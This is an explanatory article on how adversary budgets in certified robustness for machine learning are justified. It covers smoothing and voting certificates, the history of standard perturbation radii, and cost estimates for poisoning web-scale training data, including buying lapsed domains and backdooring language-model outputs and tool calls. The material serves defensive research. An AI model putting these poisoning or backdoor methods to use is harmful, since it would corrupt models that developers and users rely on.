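# Justifying Adversary Budget Assumptions in Provable Robustness Claims

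## What does a provable robustness claim assume about the attacker?

An attacker who can alter a machine-learning model's training examples, or the inputs it receives once trained, can change what the model does. Adversarial machine learning is the study of such attacks and the defences against them. Researchers test most defences by attacking their own model with the strongest methods they know and reporting how often the attacks succeed. Fewer defences come with a mathematical proof that no attack below a stated size can change the model's output. Such a guarantee is called a provable, or certified, robustness claim. The stated size is the adversary budget, an assumed limit on what an attacker can do, measured, for example, as a distance between two images or a number of training examples.

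A robustness proof assumes a budget for the attacker, so it cannot justify that budget. A bank that certifies its cheque reader against changes up to a certain size still needs some reason to think that forgers won't make larger ones.

### Altered inputs and altered training data

The US standards agency NIST (2025) distinguishes attacks partly by when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an input after training so that the model misclassifies it. The changed input is called an adversarial example, and the change is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers have printed eyeglass frames that defeat face recognition and stuck black and white patches on road signs so that a classifier no longer recognises them.

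In data poisoning, the attacker inserts, alters or removes training examples, and the trained model then behaves differently from the one its developers meant to build. A backdoor attack combines poisoning with changes to test inputs. The attacker uses poisoned examples to train the model to react to a trigger, such as a small pattern in the corner of an image, and later adds that trigger to an input. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the test inputs.

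A threat model fully describes an attacker's goal, knowledge, access and budget. Knowledge can range from only the model's answers (a black-box attack) to everything about the system (a white-box attack). Careful evaluations assume an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and chooses the attack accordingly, because defences tested against weaker attackers have often failed later. These failures are the main reason researchers want proofs. Wong and Kolter (2017) noted in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* that attackers had broken many of the defences submitted to one leading conference before the reviewers had finished.

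### The form of a certificate

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given budget changes a given prediction. It always has the form of a conditional: if the attacker stays within budget B, the prediction on this input does not change. For evasion, with g for the model and x for the input, the condition is

g(x′) = g(x) for every x′ whose distance from x is at most B.

Distance here means a norm of the change. The L2 norm is the change's Euclidean length, and the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel or feature. For poisoning, x stays fixed and the training set varies. Every model trained on a set that differs from the original by at most B examples must give the same answer on x. A prediction's certified radius is the largest budget for which its certificate holds. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) and most of the literature use this definition.

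A robustness proof is valuable mainly because it covers every change within the budget, including those that no known attack would find. It therefore holds against an attacker who has the model's weights, knows the defence and has unlimited computing time. The proof requires no assumptions about the attacker's skill or knowledge, only about which part of the system he can touch and how much of it he can change.

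Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) state these assumptions unusually plainly in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*. Their attacker knows the training data, the architecture, the initial weights and the order of examples during training, but can influence the result only by altering up to n examples. Under these assumptions, their method computes the exact worst case for one random seed, though so far only for small linear models.

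A certificate against altered inputs takes the trained model as given, which is an easily overlooked assumption about the attacker's access. If someone poisoned the training data, the procedure will certify the poisoned model's answers in the same way.

A certificate also differs from a test result in that one successful attack inside the certified radius refutes it. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, point out that a reported robust accuracy of, say, 50 percent already allows for failures, so one successful attack does not contradict it. To look for attacks that would refute a certificate, they gave wrong labels to a small share of training images, chosen because they lay close to the boundary between two classes. They then tried to make the trained model return the true labels by changing those images slightly. This worked very often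 against ordinary defences, but against two certified defences it never worked inside a positive certified radius.

### Deriving a certificate against altered inputs

Randomized smoothing certifies a prediction by taking the most frequent answer over many noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves the largest radius that can be certified from those answers alone.

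A smoothed classifier can be built from any classifier f. Given an input x, it repeatedly adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel, records the label that f gives each noisy copy, and returns the most frequent label. We write pA for a lower bound on that label's share and suppose for simplicity that there are only two labels.

An attacker now shifts x by an L2 distance of d. The noisy copies of the shifted input form a cloud of the same shape as before, with its centre moved by d. The two clouds overlap, and f gives a point the same label whichever cloud it came from. So if d is small and f labels 99 percent of the first cloud "swan", it must also label a large part of the second cloud "swan".

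How small can that part be? Cohen and colleagues show that the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the shift, with all the non-swan territory on the side towards which the attacker moves. Only the noise along the direction of the shift then matters, and that is an ordinary one-dimensional bell curve. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ its inverse. The boundary lies at distance σ × Φ⁻¹(pA) from x. After the shift the centre is closer to it by d, so the share of "swan" is at least

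Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ).

The label keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which happens exactly when d is smaller than

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(pA).

With more than two labels the same formula holds if one pessimistically gives all of the remaining share to a single rival.

With σ = 0.5 and pA = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326 and the radius R is 1.163. A shift of length 1.0 leaves the top label with at least 63 percent of the noisy copies, and a shift of 1.163 may leave it with exactly half. If pA were 0.90, the radius would fall to 0.64.

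Nobody can compute the true share for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the top label and another 100,000 to bound its share from below, with at most a 0.1 percent chance that the resulting radius is too large. About 99,100 of the 100,000 copies must agree to reach a bound of 0.99. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius is only about 1.91 at this noise level, because a finite sample cannot prove that the share is 1.

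Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps. An L2 change of 1.0 is enough to alter one value by all 255 steps, or 1,000 values by 8 steps each. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and brightening each by one step makes an L2 change of 1.52. That is outside the radius of 1.163, although no person would see the difference.

### Deriving a certificate against poisoned training data

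*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced partition voting, whose robustness proof requires only counting. A fixed rule computes a number from the content of each training example and uses it to assign the example to one of k parts. The developers train a separate model on each part. All k models vote on each new input, and the label with the most votes wins.

Inserting or removing an example changes only one part and can affect only the model trained on that part. This requires the assignment rule to depend only on the example itself. If the rule used an example's position in a list, a single insertion near the top could move all the later examples into different parts and affect every model. Training must be repeatable for the same reason, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples in each part and fix the random seeds.

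Suppose that 100 models vote on an image: 70 answer "cat", 20 answer "dog" and 10 give other labels. The proof assumes that the attacker fully controls any model whose part he touches. His best move is to turn "cat" votes into "dog" votes, since each change narrows the gap by two. After 24 changes, "cat" still wins by 46 to 44. After 25, the count is tied at 45. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the label listed first, so the prediction survives 25 changes if "cat" comes before "dog" in the list of classes, and 24 if it does not.

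Replacing an example counts as two changes, because the original and its substitute may fall in different parts and so affect two models. The vote above therefore withstands 12 replacements, whichever way ties go. *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* (Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody, 2021) instead defines a budget b under which the attacker may replace b examples, each counting once. A budget of 12 in that paper can describe the same attack as a budget of 24 in Levine and Feizi's, so anyone who compares published budgets has to check the unit first.

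With k models, the method cannot certify a budget above k/2, which is what a unanimous vote would give. Adding models raises this limit but leaves each model with less training data. On MNIST, an easy set of 60,000 handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi used 3,000 models and could certify half of the test images against 509 insertions or removals, with 93 percent accuracy. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small photographs, their best result for half of the test images was nine changes, using 50 models with 70 percent accuracy. With 250 models, they could certify half of the images against only five changes.

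The same vote also gives some protection against backdoors, since the certificate can be applied to an input that already contains the trigger. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this assumes the trigger does not work on a model trained on unpoisoned data. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) extends the idea to language models. It certifies the smallest number of poisoned examples that could make a model produce a particular harmful word or phrase, and its experiments include AI agents' tool calls when 0.5 percent of the data is poisoned.

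### Three numbers that look alike

Papers use "radius" and "budget" for three quantities that have little to do with one another.

One is the certified radius that a method computes for a single input, such as the 1.163 above. It depends on both the model and the input and varies widely, so a model has no single certified radius. Jung and Szyller applied smoothing to CIFAR-10 and found a mean radius of 0.449 on ordinary images and 0.061 on images they had deliberately mislabelled. With another certified defence, about one in twenty of the mislabelled images had a radius of zero, meaning no guarantee.

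Papers also report certified accuracy at a particular budget, meaning the share of test inputs whose predictions are both correct and certified at that budget. On the ImageNet photo dataset, Cohen and colleagues report 49 percent at a radius of 0.5, 37 percent at 1.0 and 12 percent at 3.0, choosing the best noise level for each. A correctly classified image with a certified radius of 1.163 counts towards the figure at 1.0 but not the one at 3.0. Authors choose these reporting budgets, mostly by convention.

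A real attacker's budget is how far somebody with a reason to attack this system can go. Only this number is a claim about the world, and no calculation on the model provides evidence for or against it. If attackers can make changes of length 1.5, the theorem behind the 1.163 remains true, but its condition is not met and the image has no guarantee against those attackers. Reports of certified accuracy make this easy to miss, because "37 percent certified accuracy at radius 1.0" reads like a measurement of security, but it measures the model under an assumed attacker budget.

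A single number may also be too simple a description of an attacker. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) observes that poisoning certificates usually state the tolerable corruption along only one dimension. It proposes certifying a region of combined attacker abilities, since more of one can reduce the protection against another. This would make the assumption more realistic, but the defender would have to justify several numbers instead of one.

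### What stays open within the budget

If the attacker stays within the budget, the certificate guarantees that the prediction is constant, which is a weaker property than many readers assume.

A certified prediction may be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, make this central to their argument that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Their Theorem 1 states that a certificate of a given size can belong to a correct or an incorrect prediction, so the certificate alone is not evidence of whether the input was attacked. They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class with a share of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula then gives every input a certified radius of 0.34. On a task with ten equally common classes, nine out of ten of those certified predictions are wrong.

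Certified accuracy would show the problem with this classifier because it counts only correct predictions, but computing it requires test data with known labels. A deployed system has no labels for its inputs, though it can attach a radius to each answer.

A smoothed classifier may also give no answer, because in use it takes a vote over a sample of noisy copies and abstains when the vote is too close. Cohen and colleagues note that an attacker who stays just inside the radius can push the vote towards an even split and so force abstentions at a high rate. In the worked example, a shift of 1.15 may leave the top label with only 51 percent of the vote. This produces no wrong label, but it is enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the system from working.

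The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched systematically for changes that exploit the rounding and found adversarial examples inside computed radii. When they measured the size of a change with ordinary software, they succeeded on more than half of their random linear classifiers and on up to 15 percent of inputs to a small neural network. Under a stricter measurement, success rates were lower but not zero. Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not reliably help. Their remedy, tracking the rounding error through the whole computation, does restore the guarantee, so the problem lies in implementations and can be fixed.

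An input can receive a certificate even after an attacker has changed it. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) built images that look natural, receive the wrong label and still come with a certificate. As they note, the certificates remain technically correct, because nearby images all get the same wrong label. One altered image had a certified radius of 0.24, against 0.13 for the original. On CIFAR-10 the altered images had larger radii on average than untouched ones, but on ImageNet their radii were mostly smaller, so the size of a radius is not a reliable sign of tampering.

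This result is compatible with Wong and Kolter's proof that their certificate-based detector misses no attacks, because the proof assumes a budget B. Suppose that an attacker changed an image by at most B, and that the image as received has a certified radius of at least B. Then the original lies inside the certified region and gets the same label as the altered version, so the attack did not change the label. The detector flags every input that lacks such a certificate, which causes some false alarms. Wong and Kolter add that the network "could still be predicting the wrong class" for reasons unrelated to an attack. The proof does not cover the images of Ghiasi and colleagues because the changes are much larger than the certified radius.

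Theorem 1 of Cullen and colleagues is right about a certificate on its own, but too pessimistic about one that comes with good evidence that the attacker's budget is no larger than the certified radius. Together, the certificate and the evidence rule out a successful attack of the kind the certificate covers. Cullen and colleagues accept this when the attacker's limits are known. They worry about deployers who see the word "guarantee", assume the limits and drop other precautions. They argue that a partial improvement can still leave deployers worse off, because false confidence can do more harm than the certificate does good. How often this happens is an empirical question about users, and they call for research on it.

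## Where do the standard perturbation radii come from?

Papers on adversarial inputs mostly use the same few perturbation budgets: an L-infinity radius of 0.3 on MNIST's handwritten digits, 8/255 on CIFAR-10's small photographs, and L2 radii from about 0.14 to 3 on photographs. Researchers settled on most of these values between 2014 and 2019, while working out how to fool image classifiers or defend them. They based their choices on what people can see, what a digital image can store, and which values make experiments comparable, rather than on measurements of what an attacker can do.

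### From rounding error to 8/255

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the earliest argument. An ordinary digital image stores each value in steps of 1/255 and discards anything finer, so a classifier should not change its answer when every value moves by less than one step. This budget follows from how images are stored and requires no judgement about human eyesight.

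It is also tiny. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues used a much larger radius of 0.25, or about 64 steps. They explain in a footnote that MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, so a classifier should tolerate values that stray within a band of width 0.5, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. This is a sensible requirement for a digit classifier, but it does not carry over to photographs, where the intermediate values hold most of the picture.

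*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) raised the figure to 0.3. A digit classifier hosted by MetaMind misread 84 percent of the images altered by that amount. The paper describes the changes as not affecting human recognition and advises against going above 0.4, where the attack gains little and people could tell the images apart. It also applies 0.3 to colour photographs of traffic signs and calls the result hard for humans to distinguish. That is hard to believe, because 0.3 on a photograph is 76.5 steps, almost ten times the later standard of 8.

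For larger photographs, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tried changes from 2/255 to 128/255. They capped their remaining experiments at 16/255 because changes of that size look like slight noise, if anyone notices them at all, and still cause plenty of errors. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) turns these reasons into a rule that the value should be small enough to escape human notice and large enough to make the network fail. Requiring the network to fail makes the experiment informative, but it ties the budget to the weakness of the network under test, and an attacker's abilities do not depend on that weakness.

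*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses both 0.3 and 8/255, and it became the model for much later work on defences. Mądry and colleagues trained networks on altered images, choosing at each step the most damaging alteration they could find within the budget. They say that the set of allowed changes should capture perceptual similarity, and that researchers had recently studied L-infinity limits as a natural choice. The main text gives no argument for 0.3 over 0.2, or for 8/255 over 4/255. It does give an upper limit of 0.5, because an attacker who can change every pixel by more than that can turn any image plain grey and defeat any classifier. Mądry and colleagues use this limit to discredit an earlier paper, which had reported 70 percent accuracy at 0.7 after testing only a weak attack.

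Their MNIST network kept 89 percent accuracy under the strongest attack they tried at 0.3, and their CIFAR-10 network kept 46 percent at 8/255. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) repeated the MNIST training at budgets from 0.1 to 1.0 and found that it did not succeed above 0.3, which the paper calls understandable because distortions that large are obvious. So 0.3 was also roughly the largest budget the best method of the time could handle, which may have helped it last as a benchmark.

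Goodfellow later co-wrote a critique of this line of work, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. According to that paper, the 2014 authors meant small-norm changes as an easily scored toy problem and hoped that solutions would generalise. Mądry and colleagues were already describing robustness within such a limit as "a concrete security guarantee". By the time of Redgrave and Czajka (2025), *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, papers typically tested a defence at a single value, 8/255.

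### L2 radii and what they amount to

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) took its L2 budgets from L-infinity ones by matching volumes. All images within a given L2 distance of an original form a ball, and all images within a given L-infinity distance form a cube. The paper looked for the ball with about the same volume as the cube, using the approximation

L2 radius = √(d/π) × L-infinity radius,

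where d is the number of values in the image. MNIST images have 784 values, so an L-infinity budget of 0.1 becomes an L2 budget of 1.58. For CIFAR-10, the paper converts 2/255 into 36/255, and certified defences still commonly report their accuracy at that radius.

The CIFAR-10 radius of 36/255 appears to rest on an error. The formula gives that value only if d is 1,024, the number of pixels in a 32 by 32 image. Each pixel has three colour values, so d should be 3,072, which gives about 62.5/255. Certificates at 36/255 are no less valid, but the original justification does not support choosing that radius.

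An L-infinity guarantee and an L2 guarantee are not comparable even when the cube and ball they cover have equal volume. *Advocating for Multiple Defense Strategies against Adversarial Examples* (2020) proves that the share of the cube lying inside the ball shrinks towards zero as d grows. If the L-infinity radius is ε, a change picked at random from the cube has an L2 length close to 0.58 × ε × √d, but the ball's radius is only about 0.48 × ε × √d. When d is in the thousands, the lengths of random changes vary very little, so nearly the whole cube lies outside the ball.

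Work on randomized smoothing instead reports certified accuracy at a grid of radii. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) uses steps of 0.25 from 0 to 2.25 on CIFAR-10. The largest radius a method can certify depends heavily on the noise level. With noise of 0.25, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues certify 27 percent of test images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.0. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a defence without certificates, lists L2 budgets of 1 for CIFAR-10 and 5 for ImageNet among its experimental settings.

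The usual budgets are easier to judge when each is stated in both norms. The table below gives both, assuming the attacker changes every value in the image by the same amount.

| Budget | Image | Steps per value | L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 0.3 | MNIST, 784 values | 76.5 | 8.4 |
| L2 1.58 | MNIST, 784 values | 14.4 | 1.58 |
| L-infinity 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 8 | 1.74 |
| L2 1.0 | CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 4.6 | 1.0 |
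| L2 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 3,072 values | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 224 × 224 colour, 150,528 values | 8 | 12.2 |
| L2 5 | 224 × 224 colour, 150,528 values | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| L2 1.163 | 224 × 224 colour, 150,528 values | 0.76 | 1.163 |

An L2 certificate covers every L-infinity change up to the number of steps in its row. On CIFAR-10, a certificate at 36/255 therefore does not cover brightening the whole image by one step. Covering all L-infinity changes of up to 8/255 on these images would require an L2 radius of 1.74. At a radius of 1.75, Cohen and colleagues' classifiers certify 12 percent of test images. For a 224 by 224 photograph, the required radius is 12.2, about four times the largest radius at which Cohen and colleagues report ImageNet results.

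An L2 budget of radius 1.0 lets an attacker make large changes to a few values, which an L-infinity limit of 8/255 forbids. Neither budget contains the other, so comparing "8/255" with "radius 1.0" does not show which attacker is stronger.

### Do people notice?

Authors most often justify the standard radii by saying that the changes are invisible, which can be tested. Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 paid participants through the website Prolific. Each participant saw 50 pictures of birds, 224 by 224 pixels, and said whether each picture had been tampered with. The set consisted of ten photographs, each shown in its original form and in copies altered at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. The alterations came from a standard attack on one of two neural networks. Before starting, participants saw an example altered at 8/255, and another at 1/255 to show them how hard the task could be.

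Participants almost always missed the smallest changes. A majority noticed the changes at 4/255, and more than 80 percent did at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that 8/255 may be too noticeable to count as a successful attack, and that smaller changes are the greater danger.

These rates come from people who were looking for tampering, knew what it looked like, and saw several versions of each photograph. Somebody scrolling past a picture would notice less. The rates also need to be compared with how often participants flagged untouched photographs, which the paper plots but does not discuss. And results for bird photographs at 224 by 224 pixels are weak evidence about the much coarser images of CIFAR-10. Still, they are better evidence than an author's impression of a few examples. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch, 2021) puts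 the limit of visibility on CIFAR-10 at 16/255, supported by sample images, which is four times the level at which most participants in the bird study noticed something.

If invisibility were the real criterion, the trial would support a budget of perhaps 2/255 for photographs of this size. That is enough to attack an undefended model. At 1/255, one ordinarily trained network's accuracy on the bird photographs fell from 74 percent to 0.15 percent.

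Earlier studies show how easily invisible changes get confused with changes that leave an image readable. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) asked 349 people on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, whether original and altered MNIST images were digits and, if so, which ones. They named 95 percent of the unaltered digits correctly, and about 90 percent when the attack had changed up to about 14 percent of the pixels by the maximum amount. This shows that the digits stayed readable, but not whether people saw the changes.

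*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) separated whether people can see a change from whether they can still read the digit. In the study, 200 people saw 100 altered digits that a neural network had misread and guessed which digit the machine had seen. 89 percent of them picked the machine's wrong answer more often than chance. They could evidently see the changes and tell which digit they suggested. An attacker has a much larger budget if the digit only has to stay readable than if the changes must go unnoticed.

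### How much room is there between the classes?

Another justification for a radius is based on the distance between images of different classes in the data. If two such images are a distance D apart, their balls of radius D/2 just touch. With a smaller radius, a classifier can in principle label both images correctly and give the same label throughout each ball, but with a larger one the balls overlap, and any point in the overlap would need two labels.

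This gives a ceiling on the radius, and *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* compares its MNIST budget with that ceiling. The paper's L2 radius of 1.58 is just under half of 3.24, the smallest L2 distance it reports between any two digits. The comparison only makes sense if "any two digits" means images of two different digits. The paper had chosen 1.58 by matching volumes, so it falls below the ceiling by coincidence.

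Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) use the same condition in a theorem in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*. They assume that inputs with different true labels lie at least twice the budget apart, and that the true label stays the same everywhere within the budget of each input. Under these assumptions, they prove that accuracy under attack can never fall below certified accuracy. They cite measurements by Yang and colleagues (2020) for the first assumption and describe the second as feasible because of the first.

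Separation makes robustness feasible in the sense that some labelling is constant in every ball, but the labelling people actually use may not be. If a "1" and a "7" are 3.24 apart and the first is gradually blended into the second, people might start to read a "7" after a third of the way, well inside the ball that belongs to the "1". Measured separation also depends on which images are in the dataset, and it can only shrink as more are added. Half the measured distance is therefore an upper limit on a sensible budget, and probably a loose one. It provides no lower limit and isn't based on what an attacker can do.

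### When the change alters the right answer

The perturbation radius should stay below the point at which a change alters what the image shows, because a certificate beyond that point is harmful. Suppose a model correctly labels an image "3" with a certified radius of R, but R also covers an image that any person would call an "8". The certificate then proves that the model mislabels the second image as a "3". A model that scores well at such a radius must be ignoring differences that people rely on, and certified accuracy rewards it for doing so.

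The radius at which people stop recognising an image's class is known only roughly. For L-infinity changes, it can't exceed 0.5 on a 0-to-1 pixel scale, because changing each pixel by at most 0.5 can turn any image plain grey. On CIFAR-10, Bouniot and colleagues judged from examples that people no longer recognise the class above 30/255. If that is right, the standard radius of 8/255 is safely below that limit, and so are 12/255 and 20/255.

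There may be no single good L2 budget. In the 2015 study, people still read about nine digits in ten when the attack had changed up to 112 of the 784 pixels by the maximum amount. Such a change can have an L2 length of more than 10. Yet the two closest digits in the data are only 3.24 apart, so a change of length 3.24 can turn one into the other. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network kept fairly good accuracy at an L2 budget of 4.5, but they remark that changes of this size could confuse even a person. It is therefore unclear whether keeping the original label at that budget was a success.

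A justified L2 radius for MNIST has to stay below the smallest change that alters a digit's true label. This excludes many larger changes that leave the digit readable, all of which an attacker can use. Adjusting the radius cannot fix this because the problem is the shape of the budget.

### Attackers who have no need to be subtle

Gilmer and colleagues took this further and asked who would want to make a small change. They grouped attackers by what each attacker must preserve. Some need an image that people can't distinguish from the original, and some need only to keep its content. Others need an input that looks unsuspicious, or one that carries a particular payload, such as the advertisement in a spam email. The rest can submit any input. The researchers then looked for a real product or service that fit each description.

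It found examples for every kind except the first. People who stream a pay-per-view boxing match illegally have to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but their viewers will put up with cropping and borders. A thief with a stolen phone that unlocks by face recognition can hold anything at all up to the camera. The scenarios that defence papers liked to cite did no better. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. In many cases subtlety would help the attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but in none was it a condition of success. (What attackers have done in practice is a separate question, and the evidence on it has grown since 2018.)

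The second part of the critique is that norms measure visibility badly, and it applies even if attackers do want to hide. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet it is a large change in every norm. Images at the same L2 distance from an original can look almost identical to it or obviously ruined.

Gilmer and colleagues also tried two attacks that visibly changed the image but left the digit readable to a person. They tested them on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which at the time nobody had broken within its budget of 0.3. One attack altered the background freely but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, and it reduced the network's accuracy to zero. The other drew a line across the image at a random angle, with no knowledge of the network, and needed a median of six tries to cause an error.

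They add that the easiest attack is to change nothing and wait for an ordinary mistake. Defences often make such mistakes more common. On CIFAR-10, the network of Mądry and colleagues correctly classified 95.2 percent of unmodified images after ordinary training and 87.3 percent after robust training, so its errors rose from about one in twenty to one in eight. Whether a defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. According to the paper, one defended model beats the undefended model only if at least 7.1 percent of inputs come from attackers of exactly the assumed kind. Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on part of this, arguing that errors which are easy to find and repeat matter more to security than the total number of errors.

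Gilmer and colleagues could not find a case that required invisible changes, and they acknowledge that this does not prove there is none. But the burden is on anyone who presents 8/255 as a security budget to identify at least one system whose attackers are limited to it. The more than fifty papers that Gilmer and colleagues surveyed almost never discussed such a system at length. The background attack shows that a model can be robust within the standard budget and still have no robustness to changes that a person would ignore.

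### Small changes as a minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues wrote the most careful defence of small-norm budgets. They begin by conceding that the practical impact of the research is unclear and that companies deploy vulnerable models anyway. They also accept that the usual threat model is too weak, because real attackers need not keep to a small norm, and too strong, because it lets the attacker set every input value exactly, which takes complete control over what the model receives.

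Their main reply is that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for models in security-critical uses. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, so a model that fails at 1/255 also fails against that attacker.

They have two supporting arguments. First, methods built for norms extend to some other changes. For example, one can limit the angle of a rotation and certify against every rotation within that limit. Second, nobody can define "looks the same to a person" in a form that a proof can use, and replacing the norm with a second neural network that judges similarity would only give the attacker another network to fool. This difficulty explains why researchers keep using norms, but it does not make norms a more accurate assumption.

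The minimum-requirement argument is sound where the attacker controls the input directly, as with an uploaded file. It is less obviously sound for a camera pointed at a street, since a change of one step per value might not survive printing, lighting and distance. Kurakin and colleagues tested part of this by printing altered images and photographing them with a phone, without carefully controlling the lighting or angle. A large share still fooled the classifier. So the requirement still matters for cameras, though the experiment allowed changes of up to 16/255 and the photos were taken indoors, almost straight on.

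A minimum requirement, however, justifies a different kind of number from the one a security claim needs. The argument is strongest at radii so small that nobody could dispute the right answer, such as the single step of Goodfellow and colleagues, and it weakens as the radius grows. On this reading, 36/255 on CIFAR-10 is a respectable budget despite its doubtful derivation, because a model that cannot meet it has a serious defect. Even if a model meets it, the owner still has to find out how large a change the attackers of that particular system can make.

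## How much training data can an attacker control?

A poisoning budget is easier to justify than a perturbation radius because it is a count of training examples, which come from particular websites, users and contractors. A defender can find out who is able to alter those examples and at what price.

### Estimating a budget from access and price

A defender can begin by listing the routes through which outsiders' material enters the training set, such as web pages, public encyclopaedias, user uploads and hired annotators. Each route contributes

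(examples the attacker can afford to alter) × (share of them that survives collection and filtering),

and the budget is the sum over all routes. The attacker's money remains an assumption. But it is easier to judge whether somebody would spend 1,000 dollars on an attack than whether he would keep every pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

Most later work builds on a measurement by Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. Hundreds of earlier papers had studied what poisoned data can do, but they had mostly ignored how an attacker would get it into a large dataset. Carlini and colleagues examined ten image datasets that are lists of web addresses with captions or names, from which users download the images themselves. Some of the domains have since lapsed, and anyone who buys one can choose the images that later users download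 from it. For 60 dollars a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of LAION-400M's 408 million captioned images, or about 40,000 images at 0.15 cents each.

For 1,000 dollars, an attacker could control between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of each dataset, according to the paper's text. The paper's table has somewhat different figures, including 0.05 percent for LAION-400M, perhaps because prices changed between two rounds of measurement. All these figures are lower bounds. At 0.05 percent, the attacker would control about 204,000 images, perhaps five times as many as with a budget one-seventeenth the size. The increase is smaller than the budget increase because a sensible buyer takes the domains with the most images per dollar first, so the price per image rises. Lapsed domains hosted only 0.71 percent of LAION-400M, or 2.9 million images, so an attacker who wanted more would need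 another method.

These budgets change as a dataset ages. In PubFig, a set of celebrity photographs from 2010, lapsed domains hosted 6.5 percent of the images. Even new datasets have some exposure. An attacker could have bought 0.1 percent of COYO-700M for under 1,000 dollars on the day it came out, because some domains had lapsed during the nearly one year it took to collect. A purchase affects only people who download the images afterwards, and six of the datasets now publish digital fingerprints, so anyone who checks them can detect a replaced image.

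Carlini and colleagues also estimated how much of Wikipedia an attacker could alter. Developers train on periodic snapshots, which can preserve edits that volunteers soon remove. The researchers concluded from 18 months of editing records that malicious edits could have entered the snapshot for 6.5 percent of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the figure ranged from 0.95 to 25.3 percent, with a median of 8.2. They made no edits, and they concede that bans and limits on editing would probably stop an attacker from reaching these shares. The 6.5 percent is therefore better evidence of how many articles are exposed than of how many one attacker could change.

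### From the web to the training set

An altered web page becomes a poisoned example only if a crawler, a program that collects pages, fetches it and the developers' filters keep it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured this survival rate for comments under web pages. To avoid harming real sites, they posted nothing. They took 181,857 pages from a recent crawl, found comments on 3.4 percent of them, and replaced existing comments in their own copies with short questions and answers. They then processed the pages with the software behind Dolma 3, an open dataset for training language models. The step that extracts a page's text kept 71.9 percent of the inserted comments, and 5.5 percent of those got through the filters. The chance for a page picked at random is therefore

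0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 = 0.0013,

or about one in 750.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 comments. Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to a million and consider this feasible for automated posting. The estimate may be too high because it counts every page without comments as a failed attempt. An attacker who skipped those pages would need to try only about 6,300. It could also be too low, because it assumes that any site with comments would accept the attacker's, although many have moderators and bot protection, and because companies may filter more strictly than Dolma 3 does.

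Graf and colleagues did the same calculation for online adverts and found that buying them adds practically nothing to an attacker's poisoning budget, because the text that such crawls collect does not include the content of adverts.

The survival step also changes the Wikipedia estimate. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite a conversion of the 6.5 percent into about 0.27 percent of Dolma, an earlier version of the same dataset. That conversion holds only if Wikipedia supplies around 4 percent of Dolma. In Dolma 3, according to Graf and colleagues, Wikipedia supplies 0.067 percent of the documents, and 6.5 percent of that is 0.004 percent of the dataset. Part of the sixtyfold gap may come from differences between the versions, or from counting words in one and documents in the other. Anyone using the Wikipedia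 figure as a budget should first check how much of the actual training set comes from Wikipedia.

### Percentages and counts

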